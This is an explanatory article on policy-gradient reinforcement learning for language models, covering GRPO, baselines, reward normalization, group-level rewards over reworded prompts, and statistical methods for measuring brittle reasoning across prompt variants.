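# Group-relative and group-level rewards in the reinforcement learning of language models, and whether they reduce brittle reasoning

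## Policy gradients, related prompts and the meanings of "group"

In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a language model writes answers to questions, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, call it a main way to improve the reasoning of language models. They credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the version in which an automatic check produces the score.

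Reinforcement learning usually scores each answer on its own. Group-relative methods compare several answers to the same question. Group-level rewards make an answer's score depend on how the model answers related questions, such as rewordings of the original. Ordinary training also rewards answers that are right for the wrong reasons, and the hope is that group-level rewards will teach the model reasoning that still works when the wording changes.

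### From a prompt to a reward

A prompt is the text that the model receives, such as "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many does she have left?" The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different text. Each run yields one sampled answer, also called a rollout, response or completion. The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The probability that prompt x leads to answer y, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

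A program grades answers to a problem like this one by extracting the final number and comparing it with a stored reference, 19. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The check takes little compute, but it makes mistakes. For example, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics (their precision is at least 0.99), but on average they accept only 86 to 93% of the right ones, and only 35 to 58% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same weakness and lists the usual remedies: symbolic simplification alongside exact matching, and a separate reward for writing the answer in the expected format.

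A deeper limit is that the program checks only the final number, so an answer that reaches 19 through bad arithmetic earns the same reward as one that reaches it properly. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. If the aim was to reward valid reasoning, a correct number reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

A reward like this one, which depends on one prompt and one answer only, is a per-sample reward.

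### The policy-gradient update

Training tries to raise the expected reward. For one prompt x that is a sum over all possible answers,

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and r for the reward. The sum has far too many terms to compute. But the reward does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when θ does, and the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π turns the gradient of the sum into an average over answers that the model would produce anyway:

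∇J = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

An average of that sort is easy to estimate by sampling a few answers, multiplying each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main current methods back to this step. Methods that use it are called policy-gradient methods.

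In practice there is one more ingredient, a reference value that the update subtracts from the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the classic rule, which in the notation above reads

θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, b is the baseline, and r − b is the advantage. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely, so a positive advantage raises the probability of y and a negative one lowers it.

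It may look as if subtracting b would change what the model learns. On average it doesn't, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1:

E[ b · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The baseline only makes the estimate less noisy. The proof requires b to be independent of the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the average reward of the other answers meets this condition under a per-sample reward, but not when their rewards depend on this answer.

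In a small example of the rule, the model has a single parameter θ and two possible answers to the pencil problem, 19 and 15. The probability of 19 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which starts at 0.25 (θ ≈ −1.10). The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p = 0.75 for the right answer, 19, and −p = −0.25 for the wrong answer, 15. The baseline is 0.25, the current average reward, and the learning rate is 1.

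- If the model samples 19, the advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the step is 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. The parameter rises to about −0.54, and p from 0.25 to 0.37.
- If the model samples 15, the advantage is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and the step is (−0.25) × (−0.25) ≈ 0.06. The parameter rises to about −1.04, and p to 0.26.

Sampling either answer raises the probability of the right one, but sampling the right answer raises it much more. The expected step is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875, which equals p(1 − p), the slope of p with respect to θ. Without a baseline, the step would be 0.75 for the right answer and zero for the wrong one. The expected step would still be 0.1875, but the variance of the step would be more than twice as large.

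A real answer is hundreds of tokens long, and the simpler methods multiply the log-probability of every token in it by the same advantage. If the final number is right, every line of working before it becomes more likely, including any unsound ones. Training on many prompts averages these updates, and under a per-sample reward it increases the average reward over prompts. That average doesn't depend on how success on one prompt is correlated with success on another.

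### One problem in four versions, and three things called a "group"

That gap is easiest to see with prompts that plainly belong together. The pencil problem has three close relatives.

| Variant | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many does she have left? | 19 |
| Paraphrase | Maya bought 4 boxes, each with 6 pencils inside. Her brother got 5 of the pencils. How many did she keep? | 19 |
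| Changed numbers | Maya buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many does she have left? | 17 |
| Irrelevant sentence | Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils. The shop closes in 9 minutes. She gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many does she have left? | 19 |

The rule "multiply the first two numbers in the text and subtract the third" gives the right answer to the first three variants, but on the last it wrongly gives 24 − 9 = 15. A rule like this, which gives right answers on many prompts for reasons unrelated to the problem, is called a shortcut. Shortcuts show up as brittle reasoning, where a model answers a prompt correctly but fails when somebody changes the prompt in a way that should not matter, or in a way whose effect on the answer is known.

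Papers on this subject use the word "group" for at least three different collections, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.

A group is most often a sample group, meaning a set of answers to one prompt. Suppose the model answers the original pencil problem eight times and gets two answers right. The average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most widely used method of this kind, is named after the sample group and takes its baseline from the group's mean reward. The reward is still per-sample, and the other seven answers affect only the baseline.

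A group can also be a variant group, which is a set of related prompts, such as the four variants in the table, whose answers the designer scores together. A reward that equals 1 only when the model gets all four right is a group-level reward, because no single answer determines it. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with pictures. It edits a street photo of a woman holding up a smartphone into two further versions, in which she holds a calculator or a TV remote, and asks the same question about each. Several of the tested models answered "smartphone" for all three. On the first photo alone, a guess from common sense earns the same reward as looking, so no per-sample reward on that photo can distinguish them, but the guess can be right for only one of the three versions.

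The pencil variants are less strict than the sets that Lin and colleagues build, in which every version has a different right answer by design. In the table, 19 is right for three of the four variants, so a model that had memorised "Maya, pencils, 19" would fail only on the changed numbers. A variant group exposes only the shortcuts that fail on at least one of its members. A group-level reward is also more sensitive to the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, independently each time, it will reject about a third of the sets in which all four answers are right.

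Which answers a method groups together is separate from what it uses the group for, and methods combine these choices freely. Lin and colleagues describe two ways of running GRPO on their sets without any group-level reward. One keeps a separate sample group for each version of the photo. The other pools all answers to all versions and subtracts the common average. If a model always says "smartphone", separate groups give every answer an advantage of zero, because all answers to the same version earn the same reward. Pooling gives the guess on the first photo an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and the others −1/3. Lin and colleagues object that this credits guessing. Their objection is fair for a single batch, but over many batches the effects of these advantages cancel on average, by the argument about baselines given earlier, at least before any rescaling of the advantages. Pooling then adds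 noise but doesn't change the goal, because it uses the related prompts only in the baseline and not in the reward.

The reverse combination also exists. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains a question-answering model on sets of paraphrases. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases, while the baseline is the mean reward among answers to the same paraphrase. The variant group thus defines the reward, and the sample group supplies the baseline. A sample group can also define a reward. Gao and colleagues study diversity rewards, which are higher for answers that differ from the other answers to the same prompt.

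The remaining use of "group" is for a class of prompts that may share only a label. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into bands by difficulty. They track how often at least one of eight attempts at a prompt succeeds, assign the prompt to a band by that rate (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and move it as the model improves. A geometry problem and a problem about train timetables may therefore be in the same band. Bands with a high recent loss receive more weight in the update. In Remark 2.1, they warn that "group" can mean either a set of answers to one prompt or one of these bands. They leave out the variant group, which their method does not need because it scores each answer by itself and applies the weight afterwards, as a multiplier on the advantage.

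A designer can also put all four pencil variants into the training data and score each answer separately. The reward for one variant then doesn't depend on the answers to the other three, so this method involves no group, though people mistake it for one that does. Training on more varied prompts may well help by itself, so any experiment meant to show that a group-level reward improves a model has to compare it with this simpler method on the same prompts.

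### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A always solves the first three variants but never the one with the irrelevant sentence, while policy B solves each of the four 75% of the time. Both have an average reward of 0.75, so they are equally good under a per-sample reward with equal weights. Should training treat them alike?

Ordinary training already treats policies A and B differently, but not in the way a designer would want, because B keeps improving while A is stuck. In the one-parameter case, the expected step is p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 on every variant for B and zero on every variant for A. A has nothing to gain on the first three variants and never produces a right answer to reinforce on the fourth. In a real model, the variants share parameters and no probability is exactly zero, so A might still improve slowly. Giving hard prompts more weight changes how the policies'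 values compare. With half the total weight on the fourth variant, A's score falls to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.75. But the extra weight doesn't change A's update, because A's advantage is zero and multiplying it by a larger weight still gives zero.

One can defend answering yes if the four variants stand for four questions that users ask equally often and each wrong answer does the same harm. Getting three of the four variants right then means answering three quarters of these users' questions correctly.

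The argument for answering no is that the errors suggest how each policy will do on the next prompt. A rule that multiplies two numbers and subtracts the third would produce A's record, and a model that follows it will also fail on the next problem with a stray number in the middle. B's errors are scattered, so taking a majority vote over three attempts would raise its accuracy to about 84% on every variant, while A would stay at zero on the fourth. Still, A's record doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut, and B is not clearly the better policy. B gets even the original wording wrong a quarter of the time, which makes it unreliable though not brittle, and someone who only asks the question in its first three forms would do better with A. A reward that required all four answers to be right would favour B, one that required at least three would favour A, and the plain average gives them the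 same score.

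## Comparing several answers to the same prompt

The policy-gradient rule works best with a baseline close to the average reward that the current model earns on the prompt. Nobody knows that average in advance, and it changes as the model learns. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that many developers still use, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict it. The critic is often about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the critic's prediction with the mean reward of the sample group.

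### One GRPO update

For a single prompt, the method runs as follows.

1. Sample K answers from the current model. Experiments often use K = 8, but here K = 4.
2. Score each answer. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, 0.5. This leaves 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.5. The advantages are now 1, −1, −1, 1.
5. Multiply the gradient of each answer's log-probability by that answer's advantage, average over the group, and move the parameters in that direction.

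In one line, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. All tokens of an answer share its advantage, so GRPO cannot credit a good step inside a failed answer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) weighs this against a benefit: without a critic, no errors in a critic's predictions can leak into the advantages.

The full algorithm also includes clipping and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Clipping limits how much credit an update can gain by changing a token's probability, which matters when several updates reuse the same batch of answers. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed the clipping without lowering average accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 38.3% on five English mathematics benchmarks,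 against 37.3% with standard GRPO. When they also removed the comparison between answers and trained on the raw reward, the average fell to 30.9%, below the untrained model's 32.8%. One likely reason is that their reward included 0.1 points for correct formatting. Without a baseline, a wrong answer in the right format has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. The drop was much smaller for a one-billion-parameter Llama model (20.2% to 19.0%).

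### Subtracting the mean

The mean in step 3 includes the reward it is subtracted from, so it does not meet the condition for a harmless baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which Ahmadian and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, avoids this problem by subtracting the mean of the other K − 1 rewards. In the example, the mean of the other three rewards is 1/3 for each right answer and 2/3 for each wrong one, so the advantages are 2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and 2/3.

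These are 4/3 times the values from step 3, and the match is no accident. If S is the group's total reward, then

r_i − (S − r_i)/(K − 1) = K/(K − 1) · (r_i − S/K).

RLOO's baseline doesn't depend on answer i, so its average update is the true gradient of the expected reward. Subtracting the full group mean therefore gives (K − 1)/K times the true gradient, or 3/4 of it for K = 4 and 7/8 for K = 8. This factor is the same for every prompt, and a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. So subtracting the mean only rescales the objective, at least when each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Gao and colleagues prove that this can fail when rewards depend on other answers.

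Subtracting a baseline b from the reward r lowers the variance of the update. Each answer contributes (r − b) · ∇ log π. If the length of ∇ log π is unrelated to the reward, the average squared size of this contribution is proportional to the average of (r − b)². For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success probability p, that average is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with b = p. The mean contribution is the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely a reduction in variance.

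In the one-parameter pencil model with p = 0.25 and four answers, the variance of the averaged step is 0.026 without a baseline, 0.018 with RLOO's, and 0.012 with the true average as the baseline. Larger groups narrow the gap between the last two. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a proof that GRPO's variance approaches that of an ideal estimator as the group grows. But subtracting the mean can also make the step noisier, as it does in the same model at p = 0.9, where the gradient is small for the right answer and large for the wrong one.

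### Dividing by the standard deviation

Step 4 does change the objective. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it turns the average update for a prompt into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 · arcsin(√p)].

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this result and shows that several other training methods also amount to maximising some increasing function of p. The derivative of that function is the weight on a prompt's gradient.

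| Method | Objective per prompt | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Average the gradients of the right answers only | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

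GRPO thus gives 1.67 times as much weight to a prompt that the model solves 10% or 90% of the time as to one that it solves half the time. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. A model that could solve every prompt would maximise p and all of these functions, so the choice matters only when prompts compete for the model's capacity or training stops early.

The effect is weaker with real group sizes. For K = 8, their finite-group formula gives weights of about 2.33, 1.86 and 2.33, and no prompt's weight can exceed √7 ≈ 2.65.

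The division can also reinforce shortcuts, because it gives right answers a larger advantage when they are rarer. In a group of 16, a single right answer has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, whereas eight right answers would each have an advantage of 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the boost is the same whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it. Suppose that sound reasoning succeeds 5% of the time and that, when it doesn't, a guess is right 10% of the time. The total success rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, and about two thirds of the right answers are guesses. Because right answers are rare on such a prompt, GRPO strongly amplifies all of them, including the guesses.

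### Normalization as an adaptive step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards sets a sensible step size for each prompt. In their model, the curvature of the success probability p, as a function of the parameters, is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Prompts with p near 0 or 1 therefore have little curvature and tolerate longer steps, and the division makes their steps longer.

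They prove that GRPO then has a better convergence bound than the same method without the division if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, stays below 0.4 (its maximum is 0.5). The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct output per question, and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so a step on one prompt doesn't change success on the others.

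Real training violates all of these assumptions to some degree, so Ge and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with eight answers per prompt and three random seeds. On the harder problems, the model scored 87.1% when they divided by each prompt's standard deviation, 85.3% when they divided by one value for the whole batch, and 84.2% with no division. On an easier level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 58.3%, 55.7% and 54.1%, respectively. Scores varied by about one point between seeds.

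The division no longer helped with a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 85.9% on the training prompts with it and 86.1% without it. That model already solved 68% of the prompts at the start, and the prompts it could still learn from had similar success rates, so there was little to reweight. In a separate 7B run on harder problems, training with the division scored about six points higher on a held-out test, but this comparison used only one seed.

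Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found no clear benefit from the division either. He trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on GSM8K for 80 steps. A variant without the division, which also dropped GRPO's adjustment for answer length, scored 52.9% and 54.4% on two seeds, against 52.6% for a single standard run. This is consistent with the result of Ge and colleagues, whose 1.5B runs also overlapped for the first 100 steps. On this evidence, the division helps optimisation modestly when prompts differ widely in difficulty and training runs long enough.

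### Groups with no signal

If all K answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. This happens with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K, which is close to 1 for very hard and very easy prompts.

In Hou's experiment, OLMo-2 answered 0.08% of the questions correctly when given only an instruction, so 99.4% of groups of eight would be entirely wrong. Only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would provide a learning signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of groups with a signal to about 80%, which mattered far more than any choice of normalization.

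*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes tracking the share of groups whose answers all get the same reward, and giving those answers a common nonzero advantage. Ge and colleagues instead choose prompts in proportion to their recent reward standard deviation, so training rarely uses samples on prompts the model always or never solves. This raised their 7B result to 87.1%, about one point above ordinary sampling. Choosing prompts this way saves computation but can't produce a right answer where the model never finds one.

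### Is the advantage biased?

Since uniform groups teach nothing, one can ask what the advantages look like in the mixed groups that remain. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, compare the estimate r − mean(r) with the ideal value r − p. They assume independent answers with rewards of 0 or 1 and leave out the division by the standard deviation. In mixed groups, the average baseline is

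(p − p^K) / (1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K).

For K = 8 and p = 0.1, the mean reward of a mixed group is 0.176 on average, so the advantage is on average 0.076 too low. At p = 0.9 it is too high by the same amount, and at p = 0.5 it is correct. This happens because a hard prompt yields a mixed group only when the model happens to answer correctly at least once, which raises the mean. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and groups have at most eight answers, the advantage estimate is too low with a probability above 0.63 for prompts with p < 0.5, and above 0.78 for those with p < 0.25. The same bounds apply to overestimates for prompts with p > 0.5 and p > 0.75.

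The theorem is correct, but it does not mean that subtracting the mean makes training neglect hard prompts in favour of easy ones, relative to the plain average reward. Averaged over all groups, including uniform ones, the baseline equals p, and the update is (K − 1)/K times the true gradient. Replacing the uniform groups with fresh prompts doesn't change the balance either. Those groups contributed zero, so replacing them only enlarges the total update, by the same factor for every prompt.

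Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in real data. They took prompts that Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 answers to each. On MATH, 24 of 50 prompts then had a success rate below one in eight, so the original baseline had been too high for them. On a second dataset, the same was true of 15 of 50. Neither is a majority, so this check gives the claim little support.

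Their remedy, called HA-DW, compares a prompt's success rate with the model's recent average. On harder prompts it strengthens the advantages of right answers and weakens those of wrong ones, and on easier prompts it does the reverse. When models were trained on MATH with groups of eight answers, HA-DW raised the average score over five mathematics benchmarks as follows.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
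|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 |

The gains are consistent, though Yang and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs. It is doubtful that the gains come from removing the bias. Doubling the group to 16 answers would shrink the bias at p = 0.1 by about 70%, but it raised the 4B model's average only from 46.5 to 47.0. A simpler explanation is that HA-DW changes the objective to reward success on hard prompts more, which helps on hard benchmarks.

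### What the comparison means for reworded prompts

All of these variants share one structure. Under a per-sample reward, the average update is a sum over prompts,

Σ w(p_x) · ∇p_x,

where p_x is the success probability on prompt x and the weight w depends on p_x alone. If x is the original pencil problem, its term is the same whether the model solves the paraphrase every time or never. Even a reward for getting at least one of k answers right (pass@k) would concern a single prompt.

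The arcsine objective can even score uneven success higher than consistent success. Averaged over the four pencil variants, 2·arcsin(√p) is 0.75π ≈ 2.36 for policy A (three always solved, one never) and 2π/3 ≈ 2.09 for policy B (each solved 75% of the time). A ranks higher because the arcsine curve bends upward above p = 0.5. Below that point it bends downward, so a policy that always solves one variant and never the other three scores 0.79, while one that solves each variant a quarter of the time scores 1.05. Both rankings depend only on the success rates, so any four prompts with the same rates would give the same numbers, whether or not they were related.

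GRPO may still make a model more robust to rewording. The model uses the same parameters for every variant of a problem, so learning to solve one can help with another. In the 1.5B run of Ge and colleagues, the gradients of different prompts started out nearly orthogonal and became more strongly coupled during training. But any such benefit comes from the shared parameters, so training with a per-sample reward and any other baseline could produce it too. Comparing answers to one prompt gives no direct reason to expect success on its paraphrases.

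## Measuring brittle reasoning with related prompts

A model trained on single prompts may not solve their paraphrases, so its performance on them has to be measured. This is easy to get wrong, because a low score on a set of variants can come from brittle reasoning but also from ordinary mistakes scattered over the set.

### What counts as brittle

Suppose the n variants in a group require the same reasoning, and the model answers variant k correctly with probability p_k. The model's reasoning is brittle on this group if p_k is high for some variants and much lower for others. One right answer and one wrong answer aren't enough to show that the probabilities differ in this way.

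Random error instead makes all the p_k about equal but below 1. Lack of knowledge keeps p_k low, or at the level of guessing, for every wording. A model that has never learned that a gross is 144 will fail every pencil problem that depends on this fact, however it is worded.

Brittleness is also separate from an unfaithful chain of thought, meaning written working that doesn't match the computation behind the answer. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lanham and colleagues that the written steps often have no causal influence on the final answer. A model could solve all four pencil variants while writing down working it didn't use, or fail when an irrelevant sentence is added while faithfully writing out the shortcut it used. Tests that compare final answers can't detect unfaithful working.

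### Changes that should and should not alter the answer

Paraphrasing a prompt, changing a name, reordering the facts or adding an irrelevant sentence should not change the answer. New numbers or a reversed relation should change it in a known way. For example, *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) pairs the question of whether the plant genus Marsilea or Brabejum has more species with the question of which has fewer. Software testers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a rule that links a change in the input to an expected effect on the output.

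These changes reveal different faults. A model that answers "Marsilea" to everything passes any test in which the answer should stay the same, but gets only one question of this pair right. The pencil shortcut still gives the right answer when the numbers change, but gives a wrong one when the irrelevant sentence is added.

New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and a lower score may then only show that the model is weak at multiplication. For this reason, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) kept its numbers close to the original ranges. Even a change to the text that doesn't change the answer can make it harder to read.

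### Requiring every variant to be right

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) popularised group scoring. Experts edited test items from ten datasets by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. For example, they made a negative film review positive by replacing a few phrases. A model counts as consistent on a contrast set, which contains an original item and its edited versions, only if it gets every item right. Accuracy on the edited items was up to 25% lower than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues warn that passing proves little, because nobody can write every possible edit.

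Group scoring also makes guessing much less likely to succeed. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes CircularEval, which marks a multiple-choice question correct only if the model picks the right answer under every rotation of the options. With four options, the chance of guessing right falls from 1/4 to 1/256.

But requiring several right answers lowers the score of any imperfect model. Johnson and Marasović therefore ask how consistent a model would be if its right answers were distributed at random. The table gives the simplest estimate of this for four of the contrast sets. Because these consist of pairs, the estimate is the accuracy squared.

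| Task | Accuracy | Both right if errors were independent | Both right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic parsing | 55.3% | 30.6% | 17.3% |
| ROPES (reading) | 40.1% | 16.1% | 17.6% |
| MC-TACO (reading) | 26.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| PERSPECTRUM (stance) | 88.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same all-correct score, but the parser's score is far below what chance would give and the ROPES model's is slightly above. A parser that analyses both sentences of a pair the same way would score below chance, since the analysis can be right for only one of them.

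Scores above chance are harder to interpret because the chance calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult. If some pairs are easy and others hard, right answers cluster in the easy pairs, and the all-correct score rises above chance even if the model is no less sensitive to wording.

### Telling noise from a variant that always fails

A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each of five variants correctly gets all five right only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, even though no variant is harder for it than the others. The three models below each average 80% accuracy.

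| Success rates on the five variants | All five right |
|---|---|
| 80% on each | 33% |
| 95% on four, 20% on one | 16% |
| 100% on four, 0% on one | 0% |

Only the last two are brittle, but a score of 33% would look like a serious failure to anyone who expected something near 80%.

The same multiplication appears in real data. Eltahir and colleagues asked models several questions about one passage and pooled all the answer options into a single list. When they raised the number of questions from three to six, Qwen3-32B's all-correct rate fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%. If errors were independent, the all-correct rates would be 0.70³ ≈ 34% and 0.64⁶ ≈ 7%. Brittleness can't explain the fall, because these were different questions rather than variants of one.

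Repeated sampling separates the two causes. If the true success rate on a variant is 80%, the probability of five failures in five attempts is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so five failures on one variant while the others keep succeeding are very unlikely to be bad luck. Detecting smaller differences takes more samples. With 20 attempts per variant, the difference between success rates of 80% and 60% has a standard error of 14 points, which is too large to conclude much. With 100 attempts, the standard error is about 6 points.

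For a whole group, let q_k be the observed success rate on variant k after M attempts, and s² the sample variance of these rates. Some of s² is sampling noise, which one can estimate and subtract:

variance between variants ≈ s² − mean[q_k(1 − q_k)] / (M − 1).

This is zero on average for the model that solves each variant 80% of the time, and 0.2 for the model that always solves four variants and never the fifth.

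Many evaluators instead set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token. This makes the results repeatable, but a model that gives two answers almost equal probability can still switch between them when the wording changes slightly. Its uncertainty between the answers then looks like sensitivity to the wording.

### Problems turned into templates

Mirzadeh and colleagues converted 100 GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models on these sets, mostly at temperature zero. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered scores by up to 65%.

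They also took the spread between test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. But if a model had an independent 85% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 16 points by chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* that claims about language models need more statistical checking of this kind.

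The comparison with the original problems is somewhat better evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was on the high side of the distribution, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some originals had leaked into the training data. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so a slightly easy set would raise all their scores. The results are also old, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 retest of frontier models, objects to citing them as though they still applied.

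Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, combined templates with group scoring. They generated up to five variants of each problem from three mathematics contests (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25), and reported both the average accuracy over variants and a strict score that credits a problem only if the model answers every variant correctly. They found that the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning dropped by an average of 47.9%, 58.8% and 72.9% on the three contests, respectively.

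Those averages compare one success on the original problem with up to five successes on its variants. By that measure, a model that solves every version of a problem 80% of the time "drops" by 59%. The averages also include a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning in question. Without it, the five remaining 7B models have these average declines relative to the original problems:

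| Contest | All variants right | Average over variants |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| AIME24 | 56.6% | 14.1% |
| AIME25 | 67.4% | 10.3% |

A fall of 10 to 14% in average accuracy is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the headline result suggests. Yao and colleagues sampled several answers to each variant, then repeatedly drew one answer per variant to estimate the strict score. This makes the estimate less noisy, but a model with an 80% chance of answering each of five variants correctly still has an expected strict score of 33%. The repeated answers could also be used to estimate the variance between variants, which would measure brittleness more directly.

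### Results from 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied meaning-preserving changes to eight standard benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols or blank space | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
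| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, while typos hurt every model. Taking the worst of several changes inflates these numbers somewhat, since the worst result is partly due to chance. The models also had to reply with only the letter of an answer, so the table measures quick answering more than reasoning. But in a separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, written reasoning reduced the loss from word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

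Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so, as they acknowledge, these shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording. The bounds can be very loose. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each version of every question correctly, wording would have no effect, yet nearly all of the variance would be counted as differences between versions.

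In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested logical deduction. They started from problems written in formal logic and applied 20 kinds of change that can't affect the right answer, such as reordering the premises or adding "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion. A language model then translated the problems into English. Six models judged whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown in 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten problems. The two answers differed in 20.8% of pairs for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most stable model, and in 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, the least stable.

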